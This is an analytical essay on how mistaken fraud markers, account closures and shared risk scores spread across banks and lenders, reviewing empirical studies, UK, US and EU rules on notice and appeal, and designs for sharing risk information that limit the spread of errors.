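A hypothetical online marketplace earns £50,000 a year from 500 lawful adult comics. The owners believe almost all comply with the card network's rules but can't be sure about every one. If keeping the comics carries a 1% chance of losing card payments, which would cost the business £10 million, the expected loss is £100,000. The marketplace does better to remove all 500, including those that comply. Other marketplaces face much the same calculation, so an artist whose comic complies may find that none of them will sell it.

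In this case the companies share a rule, and nobody has calculated a risk score for the artist. The artist can read a written rule, unlike a secret score, and change the comic to comply. But that helps only if the marketplace is willing to check individual comics.

Government sanctions are the most extreme case. With few exceptions, American banks, card companies, online shops and software providers must refuse to deal with anyone on the US government's list. Foreign companies may do the same to protect their own access to American banks and suppliers. A person can therefore lose a bank card, an email account and a hotel booking because of one entry on the list. Unlike in the TransUnion cases, the companies have identified the person correctly.

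Each of these companies will almost certainly refuse a listed person, so applying to more of them is pointless. Better matching would help other people with similar names but would make the listed person's exclusion more complete. If the listing is unjust, only the government or a court can correct it.

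## How one refusal leads to the next

In a cascade, a refusal creates new records or signals that cause further refusals, whereas the many refusals that follow a sanctions listing all come from the same entry. By the time somebody corrects the first mistake, the care worker in Leeds may have a marker, a lower credit score and unpaid bills, any of which can deter the next institution. Some of these links are well documented, while others are plausible but nobody seems to have measured them.

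### New records from applications and closures

In Britain, Cifas members normally have to file a marker when they refuse someone for fraud. In the United States, just applying can leave a record. When a bank or shop looks someone up in ChexSystems, the agency adds the inquiry to that person's file. A sample report from ChexSystems (2025) says the agency may include these inquiries in its reports to others. The sample entry shows who inquired, when and for how much, but not what the inquirer decided, so a bank that finds six inquiries in one month can't tell whether the person was comparing offers or kept getting refused.

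The file can also affect accounts the person already has. FIS, which sells screening services to banks, offers a component called Sentry that monitors customers after they open an account, looking for later inquiries and closures. Its stated purpose is to decide whether the customer still meets the account's terms. If the café owner in Ohio has accounts at two banks and one account is closed, the other bank can find out. How often the second bank then closes its account too appears to be undocumented.

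### Applications and expensive loans

A British fraud marker does not directly lower a credit score, but Which? warns that several rejected applications will, and people who don't know about their marker have reason to keep applying. Which? does not estimate the size of this effect.

Researchers have better measurements of what happens when people turn to an expensive lender. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, studied a British lender whose typical first loan was £200 for six months, at annual interest rates averaging more than 700%. Its shops assigned new applicants to loan officers more or less at random, and some officers approved far more people than others. Comparing applicants who met lenient and strict officers therefore separates the effect of the loan from the characteristics of the people who apply for one.

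Taking the loan cut the average applicant's credit score by 4.7%, or about 25 points, within the same quarter, although the borrowers had not fallen behind on their other debts. They went on to apply for more credit, but their borrowing from banks and credit cards did not rise.

The 2017 draft also reported more defaults later, which would partly justify the lower scores. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2020), reports that the loan reduced later bank credit but did not affect repayment. The lower scores therefore look more like a mistake, since whether these borrowers got the loan depended on which officer they happened to meet.

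The loan did not change the scores of applicants whom lenders already considered high risk. A new bad sign probably matters most to people whose files were clean.

### Interrupted payments

When a bank closes an account, the direct debits stop. Banks normally have to give 30 days' notice, but Which? points out that there is no minimum if they suspect fraud, so a customer may have only a few days to make other arrangements. Even when a complaint succeeds, the bank very rarely reopens the account and typically gives the customer an apology and some compensation instead.

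Suppose the bank closes the care worker's account on the 28th, with wages due on the 30th and rent on the 1st. The employer's payment bounces, the rent and phone payments fail, and the phone company reports a missed payment to a credit agency. A lender who checks the file a year later sees the missed payment but not the account closure that caused it. Unlike the original suspicion, this record is accurate, so the care worker can't have it removed as an error.

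Each step in this example is plausible, but no study seems to have followed customers from a mistaken closure to their later credit records. The nearest evidence comes from Peru, where researchers observed what happened after a downgrade that contained no new information.

### A meaningless downgrade in Peru

Peruvian lenders rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) in a public registry. If a bank that holds at least 20% of someone's debt gives a bad rating, all other lenders must adopt it. Because many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and US dollars, Garmaise and Natividad could find borrowers whose ratings worsened by chance (*Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, 2017).

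Suppose someone has 19% of their debt in an overdue dollar loan and 81% in a sol loan from another lender, which they repay on time. If the dollar strengthens, the overdue loan may pass 20% of the total, and the sol lender then has to downgrade the borrower. If the overdue loan were also in soles, the borrower would keep their good rating on the other loan.

The researchers compared borrowers just above and just below 20%:

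- **Ratings:** The average rating worsened by 0.06 to 0.09 of a class in the first two months, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after five months.
- **Borrowing:** Loan balances did not change in the first year. They were more than 30% lower by the second year and more than 35% lower by the third.
- **Leaving the market:** After three years, the downgraded borrowers were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have stopped using consumer credit altogether, compared with an overall rate of 15%.
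- **Serious arrears:** They were also 2.7 points more likely to have had a loan in court collection, compared with 13% on average.

This happened even though the borrowers reacted sensibly. Those who already had a loan in court collection were 12 percentage points more likely to pay one off within a year. The banks could have worked out that the exchange rate had caused the downgrade, but Garmaise and Natividad suggest they may not have thought it worth the effort. A bank that finds another member's fraud marker has a similar reason not to investigate.

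The effect on borrowing is surprisingly large for such a small, brief downgrade, and several of the estimates are barely statistically significant. Everyone in the sample had one loan with a much worse rating than the rest, so the results may not apply to people with clean records. Still, the study is the best evidence that a bad record can keep harming people after it is gone.

### Closures as training labels

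An account closure can also lead a model to flag similar customers. AML AI, a Google product that scores bank customers for money-laundering risk, is trained on each bank's past investigations. According to Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, an investigation counts as positive if the bank ended the relationship with the customer and negative if the bank finished investigating without doing so. The label therefore reflects the bank's decision, whether or not the customer laundered money.

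The risk-scoring software needs records of customers who left after an investigation to create useful labels, and it reports an error if the data contains none, according to Google Cloud's *Data validation errors*. Google also recommends retraining every month, so a mistaken closure in March could affect scores in April.

Testing a model against past decisions doesn't reveal mistakes in those decisions. Google Cloud's *AML AI glossary* describes a measure called observed recall, which is the share of past positive cases, such as closures, that a model would have scored as high risk. Suppose a bank closed 40 accounts last year, 15 of them by mistake. A new model that catches all 25 launderers and clears the 15 honest customers has an observed recall of 62.5%, while one that also repeats all 15 mistakes gets 100%.

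Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* states that the product uses only the data a bank provides. A mistake therefore won't reach other banks through shared data, but it can affect similar customers at the same bank, such as another café owner who regularly deposits cash.

Early Warning, an American agency similar to ChexSystems, sells a score that many banks can use. According to its product brief *Predict New Account Risk* (2019), the score predicts whether an account will close within nine months because of mismanagement or first-party fraud (fraud by the customer). The score's inputs include shared records of fraud and account abuse. A closure at one bank can therefore be both an outcome the score is meant to predict and a reason for the same customer to get a worse score at another bank.

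Early Warning's *Faster, Smarter Account Opening* (2024) reports that a newer version predicts fraud 63% better than the original and produces far fewer false positives. But if the company counts an account as fraudulent whenever a bank closed it for fraud, part of the improvement could come from better predicting the banks' mistakes.

The product documents show that closures can become labels, but not how much harm this does. The best estimate still comes from a simulation by Pombal and colleagues, in which treating refusals as confirmed fraud led to many more false positives among older applicants. No bank or vendor appears to have published a similar measurement from a live system.

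### Missing evidence about refused people

A bank that turns people away doesn't find out how they would have behaved as customers, even if it never labels a refusal as fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

More data of the same kind can't solve this problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that shows why, adapted here to lending. A lender knows whether a quarter of its applicants repaid, and half of those did. One model predicts that everybody repays and another that nobody does, so each is wrong about half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about only 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If none would have, the figures are reversed. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, however many years it collected them.

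A bank can limit its uncertainty about the people it refuses only by making an assumption or by finding out more about them. Suppose 1% of accepted customers with a certain profile commit fraud, and the bank assumes that the odds of fraud among refused people with the same profile are at most ten times higher or lower. The fraud rate among the refused people could then be anywhere from 0.1%, which would make them safer than the accepted customers, to 9.2%.

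Shared scoring makes a mistaken refusal harder to correct. When banks judge separately, an honest person refused by one bank can build a record of good conduct at another. If all the banks rely on the same judgment, they all refuse that person, who never gets to build the record that could have corrected the mistake.

Learning the outcomes of a few well-chosen people can remove much of the uncertainty. In experiments with loans whose outcomes were known, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing the ones that would reduce the uncertainty most removed a median of 61% of it, compared with 16% for a random choice. The method assumes that the outcomes already exist and can be recovered, perhaps by linking records from another institution. People refused everywhere have no outcomes to recover, so a bank would first have to open accounts for some of them. Choosing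 these people carefully might take fewer accounts than the random sample suggested earlier.

AML AI allows "exploratory" alerts, which a bank can raise to improve its data even when it does not suspect the customer. These alerts can uncover launderers the model misses, but they can't show that an account the bank has already closed was harmless.

### How many records one mistake produces

A simple model illustrates how the links add up. It is not an estimate for any real market. Suppose each adverse record causes m further records on average. One mistake produces m records in the first round, m² in the second, and so on, so the total including the first is

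1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

as long as m is less than 1.

| m | Records in all | Left after deleting only the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

If m is 1 or more, refusals keep spreading until the person runs out of institutions or the records expire. The last column applies once the cascade has ended. Deleting the first record before anyone acts on it prevents all the others.

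We can write m as the product of three quantities: the number of applications a person makes after each new record, the share refused because of that record, and the share of those refusals that leave another record. If a person makes four applications, half are refused because of the record, and one in five of those refusals leaves a new one, m is 0.4 and the total is about 1.7 records. With eight applications, m is 0.8 and the total is 5. Applying more widely is the obvious response to a refusal, and it works when institutions judge separately and keep no records, but it can make matters worse in a cascade.

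Checking the record has the opposite effect. If each institution corroborates the record and this halves the share of applications that fail because of it, m falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the total falls from 5 to about 1.7.

Outcomes also vary widely between people. If the number of further records varies at random around 0.8 (following a Poisson distribution), 45% of mistakes lead to no further records, while the rest lead to a total of about eight each. A bank that checked only a handful of its mistakes could see little harm and miss the few that ruined somebody's finances.

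The model's main simplification is that m stays constant. The British loan study suggests that m falls as a person's file gets worse, which would make very long cascades less likely. Real records also differ in importance. An inquiry, for example, does much less damage than a fraud marker.

### Studies of records that disappear

Researchers can estimate the effect of a shared record by tracking what happens when it disappears from a person's file. The person's past stays the same, so any sudden change probably comes from what lenders and employers can see. In both of the main studies, records restricted credit, but the results for employment differed.

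Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used a Swedish policy change that shortened how long defaults stayed on credit reports. Among people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans, they compared those whose records disappeared sooner with those whose records stayed longer.

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) compares people who filed for two kinds of bankruptcy in the United States. Under Chapter 13, people repay part of their debts over several years, while under Chapter 7 they give up assets instead. Credit bureaus remove the bankruptcy flag after seven years for Chapter 13 and after ten for Chapter 7. The paper measures how the two groups' circumstances changed when only the Chapter 13 group lost its flag, using credit records for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

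| | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the study measures | One more year of a default record | Removal of a seven-year-old bankruptcy flag |
| Credit | Falls, by about a quarter as much as earnings | Card limits rise by 48% over three years |
| Employment | 3 percentage points lower | No clear change; a gain above 0.4 points is unlikely |
| Earnings | About $1,000 a year lower | No clear change; a gain above 0.4% is unlikely |

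In the American study, the average credit score rose by only 9 points, from 594, when the flag disappeared. But card limits grew by $1,328, and the share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year, from 41%, so a single record affected several kinds of lending. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, found similar gains in scores and card limits among 246,000 people, including some whose flags concerned debts that a lender had written off.

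Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference in employment results to how common financial trouble is in each country. Fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similar share were behind on other loans, whereas about 21% of American households were late with debt payments. A bad credit record is therefore a much stronger signal in Sweden.

Researchers tested whether bankruptcy flags give employers useful information. People with recently removed flags, which new lenders and employers could no longer see, were nearly twice as likely as others with similar scores to fall behind on a mortgage. But they were about as likely as other workers with similar starting pay to be in the same job three years later, so employers would have lost little by ignoring the flags.

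The age of the flags may matter too, since an employer probably cares less about a seven-year-old bankruptcy than about a recent default. Dobbie and colleagues partly addressed this by studying state laws that restrict employers' credit checks. These laws had no measurable effect on people who had filed for bankruptcy four to six years earlier. This result doesn't cover the first few years after filing, when a new record might do the most harm.

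The studies suggest that a record's effects spread easily within the sector that created it, and spread to other sectors if decision-makers there see the record as an unusual and relevant warning. A fraud marker probably resembles the Swedish records more than the American ones. The 375,000 misuse markers that Which? counted would cover at most about 0.7% of British adults, so a marker is unusual. It also implies dishonesty, which worries employers more than debt does, and Cifas members can search for it before they hire someone. But this is an inference from studies of credit records, and there seems to be no comparable study of fraud markers.

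The records in both studies were also accurate. The people had defaulted or gone bankrupt, so their gains from removal came partly at the expense of lenders who could no longer see a real risk. The harm can grow when many records are removed at once. In 2012 a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting certain defaults, which affected 21% of adults. According to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, the registry then no longer distinguished these people from those who had never defaulted. Lenders who can't tell the two groups apart may charge both more. Removing a mistaken fraud marker doesn't cause this harm, because it makes the information about that person more accurate.

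## Notice, explanation and appeal

Before life returns to normal, the care worker in Leeds, who did nothing wrong, has to find out that a flag exists, discover who made it, learn the reason, have it corrected, and get the correction to every institution that received the flag. If four in five honest people who reach each step complete it, only about a third complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union help with some of these steps, but several make exceptions for suspected fraud, which is the suspicion the care worker needs to answer.

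### Finding out about a flag

For most people the only sign of a flag is a refusal. Cifas says a member that turns someone down should explain why if asked, and should name any fraud prevention service it used. Anyone can also ask Cifas for a free copy of their own data, and it has to answer within a calendar month of receiving a complete form. Both routes depend on the person suspecting that a database is involved, and they may still ask the wrong one. Chambers' *Blacklisted* (2022) names Cifas, National Hunter and National SIRA as the three main fraud databases in Britain.

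People can also be flagged for fraud when they try to check their own credit file. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3140140*, a Mr C tried to register online with the credit agency Equifax in September 2020 to see his credit record. Equifax blocked the account on suspicion of fraud and filed a marker with Cifas. He did not want to provide all the identification Equifax asked for, and when he tried again six months later, it added another marker. Equifax called the marker protective, but it initially affected his ability to get a financial product. Experian, another credit agency, filed a marker because it was unsure who had asked for a Mr T's credit file, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN5262614*. The agencies have reason to be cautious, since a credit file is very useful to an impersonator. But people who have just been refused by a bank have good reason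 to check their file, and some of them will have a new address or phone number that fails the identity check.

American law does better at this stage, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company that refuses someone based on a report to name the agency that supplied it, even if the person doesn't ask. The person then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and the agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

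These duties do not apply when a bank acts on its own records. If the café owner's first bank in Ohio closes the account because of its own alerts, the Act does not require it to explain anything. If a second bank then rejects the owner because of a ChexSystems file, it must name ChexSystems. The owner therefore learns about the record from the second bank rather than from the first, whose closure of the account led to the record.

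### Which vendors American law covers

The Act applies to a vendor only if what it sells is a consumer report. Roughly, a consumer report is information about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life that clients use, or that the vendor expects them to use, to decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things.

Vendors of fraud checks have two main arguments for staying outside this definition. The first is that their products establish who someone is or whether a transaction is genuine, not whether the person is eligible. Many vendors' contracts accordingly forbid clients to use the product for eligibility decisions. The second is that they only supply software or pass on somebody else's data. TransUnion argued similarly in *Cortez* that another company maintained the terrorist-list data behind its alerts, but the court rejected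 the argument.

The eligibility argument is fairly strong when a failed check just leads to another way of proving identity, but weak when it ends the application. A bank that rejects everyone above a certain fraud score is using the score to decide who gets an account, regardless of the contract's terms. The same product could therefore fall under the Act at one bank but not at another, depending on how each uses it.

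In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule that would have brought many more data brokers under the Act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. For now, a person who wants to dispute a fraud score may first have to persuade a court that the vendor has any legal duty to them.

### Britain's rules on closures

Since 28 April 2026, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) have required British banks to give 90 days' notice, instead of two months, before closing an account. In the notice, the bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and describe how to complain to the bank and the ombudsman. Similar duties apply when one of the designated banks refuses an applicant a basic account and gives a reason.

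The rules cover only contracts that began on or after that date. Cavaglieri writes in *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* that providers can decide whether to treat customers with earlier contracts the same way. A person who opened an account in 2019 may therefore still get two months' notice and no reason.

The exceptions matter more for someone with a fraud flag. A bank need not give notice or an explanation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, including fraud and money laundering. The same applies if it can't complete the customer checks that money-laundering rules require. An earlier draft required a reasonable belief that the crime was taking place. Banks and trade associations objected that this standard was too difficult to meet, and the government accepted their argument, according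 to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025).

The objection has some merit, since a bank that must report a suspected launderer can hardly be expected to keep the account open for 90 days. But most of the 453,230 relationships that banks ended over financial crime in 2024/25 would probably have fallen under an exception, so the new rules mainly help customers whom a bank finds unprofitable or unwelcome.

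If a customer has abused the bank's staff or obtained the account by giving incorrect information, the regulations let the bank skip the 90 days, but it must still send a notice with reasons and complaint rights without delay, unless another law prevents it. A suspected money mule has no right to this notice. The same rule could have covered suspected fraud, and it would not have forced the bank to keep the care worker's account open any longer.

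The government expects the rules to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years. It did not put a monetary value on the benefits to customers, which it described as a better experience during closures and a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence.

### The secrecy of suspicious activity reports

Banks often cite the secrecy of suspicious activity reports when customers ask why their account was closed. US law bans revealing a report or any information that would show that one exists. In Britain, telling a customer about a report can be a crime if it is likely to prejudice an investigation.

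In September 2026 five American agencies explained how little this secrecy covers. According to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, the law keeps the report confidential but not the facts behind it. A bank can discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that worried it. It can also ask where money came from and tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It can do all this even if a well-informed customer could guess from the conversation that the bank had filed a report.

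If the bank told the café owner that it was closing the account because of weekly cash deposits between $9,000 and $9,900, the owner could bring till records to the next bank before making the first deposit there.

But the statement does not require banks to explain anything, and it advises them to take precautions and consider each case separately. Banks break the law if they reveal a report but risk nothing by staying silent, so cautious banks will probably stay silent. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory.

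The agencies also confirmed that banks can discuss suspicious transactions with other banks. If a bank shares only its suspicion and not the facts behind it, the other bank can't judge those facts for itself, so a mistaken suspicion spreads, and the customer may never learn of the conversation.

### Explanations in the European Union

European data-protection law gives people rights against automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the rights to contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. Before the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling in 2023, these rights could be hard to exercise. The lender made the decision without knowing how the credit agency had calculated the score, and the agency could claim that it hadn't decided anything. The court ruled that the score counts as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so the agency, which knows how the score was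 calculated, must honor these rights.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of which personal data the company had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could make sense of it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

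For example, a vendor could tell the care worker that the phone company would have accepted the application without the marker. This would identify the cause without revealing the other inputs or their weights. Such counterfactual explanations work less well for a score that combines hundreds of small signals, since changing any one of them may not change the decision.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake.

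Neither case was about fraud, but the same reasoning ought to cover a fraud score if banks reject nearly everyone it flags. However, the law also lets member states restrict the right of access to protect criminal investigations, so how much a flagged customer learns could vary from country to country.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. It imposes duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, and gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on them. The high-risk duties for credit scoring take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*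 (2026).

Credit risk and fraud are not always clearly separate. Early Warning's American score, for instance, predicts both account mismanagement and fraud by the customer. A European vendor with a similar product would have good reason to describe it as fraud detection. Yet a fraud accusation usually harms a person more than a low credit score does, and the honest applicant has fewer rights under the Act to find out about it.

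### Having a mistake corrected

An American who finds an error in their ChexSystems file can dispute it. ChexSystems normally has 30 days to check with the bank that supplied the information, and it must delete anything it can't verify. Disputes work well when a record belongs to someone else or shows a debt the person has paid.

It helps the café owner much less. If the file shows that a bank closed the account over suspicious deposits, the bank will confirm that it did. The record is accurate, but checking it against the bank's files doesn't test whether the suspicion was reasonable.

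British procedure asks the more useful question, whether the bank had enough evidence for its marker. It takes longer, though:

1. The person asks Cifas for their data, which can take a month.
2. They complain to the company that filed the marker, which has eight weeks to respond.
3. If the company stands by the marker, they can ask Cifas to review it or take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.
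4. If everything else fails, they can sue.

Revolut's *Cifas Marker* tells customers who disagree with the company's final decision that complaining again won't overturn it, and directs them to Cifas. But customers have six months from the bank's final decision to go to the ombudsman, according to Gherson's *Challenging a CIFAS marker*, so someone who waits for a slow Cifas review could miss the deadline.

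The ombudsman also can't consider complaints about the fraud databases, only about the financial businesses that pass information to them, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*. If a phone company or a shop had filed the care worker's marker, the care worker could only ask Cifas for a review, complain to the data-protection regulator, or go to court.

Customers may not know what they have to disprove. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5623832*, Mrs A said she couldn't provide evidence because she didn't know why the company had filed the marker. The care worker would have the same problem. A message from the former flatmate about old bills might settle the matter, but only if the care worker knows the £900 payment is the issue.

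The Financial Ombudsman Service resolved 46% of its cases within three months and 77% within six in 2025/26, excluding disputes about motor finance commission (*Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026*, 2026). Including the earlier stages, someone who pursues a marker to the end can expect to wait six to nine months, and often longer. That is much shorter than six years, but a long time to manage without an account that can receive wages. Tim Thomas, a director at a law firm that handles 40 to 60 disputes over closures and markers a year, told Which? that one removal had taken two years. He generally gets the best results by dealing with the bank directly, and described suing as extremely expensive.

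Compensation is modest. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4993723*, an investigator recommended £300 for the distress a marker had caused, but the complainant thought this too little given the marker's effect on him. The service spends an average of £1,175 on each case it resolves, so correcting a mistake can cost several times what the customer receives.

A bill that the government introduced in May 2026 would narrow the ombudsman's discretion. If a company had followed the relevant FCA rules, the ombudsman would have to find that it had acted fairly. Cifas sets the evidence standard for markers, so the change may not affect them much. It could matter more for closures, where a bank might argue that it had followed the FCA's rules even though its suspicion was wrong.

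### What the complaint figures show

The ombudsman's figures on closures have risen since 2022, and the service has not published an uphold rate for them since 2023/24. Which? earlier found at least 1,389 complaints about current account closures in 2022/23, 25% of which were upheld. Cavaglieri's count is higher but appears to cover more kinds of debanking.

| Year | What the figures cover | Complaints | Upheld |
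|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | Debanking | 2,683 | 27% |
| 2023/24 | Debanking | 3,858 | 36% |
| 2024/25 | Debanking | about 4,000 | not published |
| 2025/26 | All financial complaints | 214,872 | 30% |

The Financial Ombudsman Service's overall uphold rate fell to 26% between April and June 2026, or 30% without motor finance, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*. Even the breakdown by product doesn't separate out people who were wrongly flagged. The service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* counts 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26, but 18,900 of these concerned fraud and scams, and many of those presumably came from victims who wanted their money back.

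The 36% uphold rate does not measure how many closures are mistaken. Banks closed about 408,000 accounts in 2023/24, so fewer than one closure in 100 led to a complaint to the ombudsman. Honest customers have more reason to complain than money mules, which pushes the uphold rate above the true error rate. But, as with disputed markers, many honest customers never reach the ombudsman.

The 36% uphold rate implies that about 1,390 complaints succeeded. If the ombudsman decided every case correctly, and upheld a complaint only when the closure was a mistake, estimating the total number of mistaken closures would still require knowing what share of the customers affected by them complained.

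| Share of wrongly closed customers who go to the ombudsman | Mistaken closures | Share of all closures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2,800 | 0.7% |
| 10% | about 13,900 | 3.4% |
| 2% | about 69,000 | 17% |

All three rows fit the published figures equally well. The assumptions are also generous, since the ombudsman sometimes upholds a complaint over short notice even when the bank had good reason to close the account.

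Trends in the uphold rate are also hard to interpret. Since April 2025, the ombudsman has charged claims companies and other professional representatives for bringing cases. Their share of all complaints fell from 50% to 18% in a year, and a change like this can move the uphold rate even if banks behave no differently.

American complaint data are becoming less useful. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and is changing its complaint system because of abuse by credit-repair firms and social media influencers. The agency also plans to stop publishing customers' descriptions of what happened because it considers them one-sided, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*. Although they are one-sided, outsiders need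 them to search complaints for particular words, as Reuters did to look for accounts closed for political or religious reasons.

### Getting the correction to everyone

Removing a marker from a shared database corrects the record for every member at once, but it does not by itself change decisions that members have already made.

In the EU and Britain, data-protection law requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to tell every recipient of the data about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data describes asks who the recipients are, the organisation must tell them. A database that logs its searches should be able to do both without difficulty.

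In the United States, a bank that discovers it has reported something inaccurate must promptly tell the agency. The agency must then notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or two years for employers, but only if the person asks and names the recipients. If the café owner gets a record deleted in November, the agency can be required to notify a bank that saw it in July, but not one that saw it in April.

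These laws do not require an institution that receives a correction to reopen an application it has refused. The care worker can reapply to the second bank, though that puts yet another application on file. The first bank is unlikely to reopen the closed account.

Corrections are probably least likely to reach vendors' scores. If a vendor copied the marker into its own data, deleting the original won't change the score until the vendor updates its copy. The client sees only the score and has no reason to ask whether the vendor has done so. Other records that resulted from the first mistake, such as missed payments, need separate corrections, if the person can get them corrected at all.

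### The case for secrecy

Institutions have a serious argument against explaining their flags. A launderer who learns that the bank is suspicious can move the money and destroy evidence. A fraudster who learns which signal led to the refusal can avoid it next time and tell others. FinCEN adds that disclosing suspicious activity reports could discourage banks from filing them and endanger the people who file them.

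The argument for secrecy is strongest for the details of a model. If a bank told rejected applicants that it distrusts accounts opened from a certain kind of device, organised criminals would switch devices within days. The argument is much weaker for the existence of a marker. Anyone can already find out from Cifas for free whether they have one, and a professional fraudster is more likely to know this than an honest 20-year-old. Keeping markers secret therefore mostly prevents honest people from finding out about them.

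Giving specific reasons can also help fraudsters. Take the earlier example of a million applicants, where the system flags 19,800 honest people and 9,000 fraudsters. Suppose a vague letter lets 20% of the honest people clear themselves and 2% of the fraudsters get accepted, while a specific letter raises these shares to 50% and 10%. The specific letter then helps 5,940 more honest people and 720 more fraudsters, or about eight honest people for each fraudster. These percentages are invented, and there seems to be no public study of how much reasons help fraudsters. A bank could measure this by sending specific letters to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing the two halves.

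Institutions can limit this cost in several ways.

| Approach | What an honest customer gains | What a fraudster learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the payment but not the rule | Can explain the payment | Little, having made the payment | Doesn't work for a score built from many small signals |
| Ask questions before closing | Can keep the account | That the bank is suspicious | Gives time to move money unless the bank freezes it |
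| Give full reasons later | Can correct the record | Methods that may be out of date | Much of the harm has already happened |
| Let an independent reviewer see everything | Gets a decision from someone with no stake in it | Almost nothing | Customer can't answer evidence they haven't seen |

Independent review best addresses the secrecy argument, because the reviewer can examine a bank's evidence without publishing its methods. The Financial Ombudsman Service can already accept information in confidence and give the other side only a summary. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives courts and data-protection authorities a similar role for trade secrets.

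A reviewer who sees the whole file can still reach the wrong answer. The care worker's file would show an unfamiliar sender, a £900 payment and most of the money leaving the same evening, but not that the sender was a former flatmate. Some British courts deal with secret evidence by appointing a special advocate, a lawyer who sees it and argues for the person affected but generally can't discuss it with them. Such an advocate wouldn't know about the flatmate either, since only the care worker can supply that fact.

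Independent review therefore works much better if the bank also names the payment. Under the American agencies' reading of the law, a bank can do this without revealing a report. British banks would have to avoid tipping off a suspect, so they might sometimes need to wait or get the authorities' agreement.

Cost also limits independent review. If one in ten of the 453,230 British relationships that banks ended over financial crime in 2024/25 had led to a complaint, the ombudsman would have received about 41,000 more cases than it did. Those cases would add roughly a fifth to its current caseload and, at £1,175 each, cost about £49 million a year. A sentence in the closure letter about the £900 payment would cost far less and could settle many of these disputes before they reached the ombudsman.

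## Ways of sharing risk information that limit the spread of errors

An appeal corrects a mistake for one person, usually after several institutions have acted on it. Rules about what institutions share, and how far they can rely on it, could stop many mistakes from spreading that far. The rules have to address both bad records and bad models. A mistaken record, such as the care worker's marker, causes errors wherever employees or models use it. A shared model can also produce a wrong score for someone whose records are all correct. Some remedies help with only one of these problems.

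| Design | Helps with a mistaken shared record? | Helps with a shared model's mistake? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share evidence, not verdicts | Yes | Only if the vendor reveals the inputs | More personal data changes hands |
| Record who made a flag and why | Yes | Yes, if the record names the vendor | Record-keeping |
| Require a separate check before a refusal | Yes | Yes | Staff time, some extra fraud |
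| Ban flags that rest only on other flags | Yes | Yes, if scores count as flags | Hard to enforce |
| Set expiry dates | Yes | No | Fraudsters who return later |
| Send corrections to every recipient | Yes | Only if they reach the training data | Logging every disclosure |
| Guarantee a basic account | Yes | Yes | Fraud through those accounts |
| Accept some people at random near the threshold | Rarely | Yes | Some extra fraud |
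| Use different models at different banks | Not if they all read the same record | Yes | Weaker models |
| Combine several models into one | Not if they all read the same record | Yes | Building and feeding all the models |

### A separate check at each bank

Suppose five banks share a flag that falls on 2% of honest people and 90% of fraudsters. If the banks refuse everyone flagged, 20,000 of every million honest people can't open an account at any of them, while 10% of fraudsters can still open one. Now suppose each bank treats the flag only as a reason to run its own check, which still refuses 10% of the wrongly flagged people. If the five checks are independent, all five banks refuse 0.02 × 0.1⁵ of honest people, or 0.2 per million.

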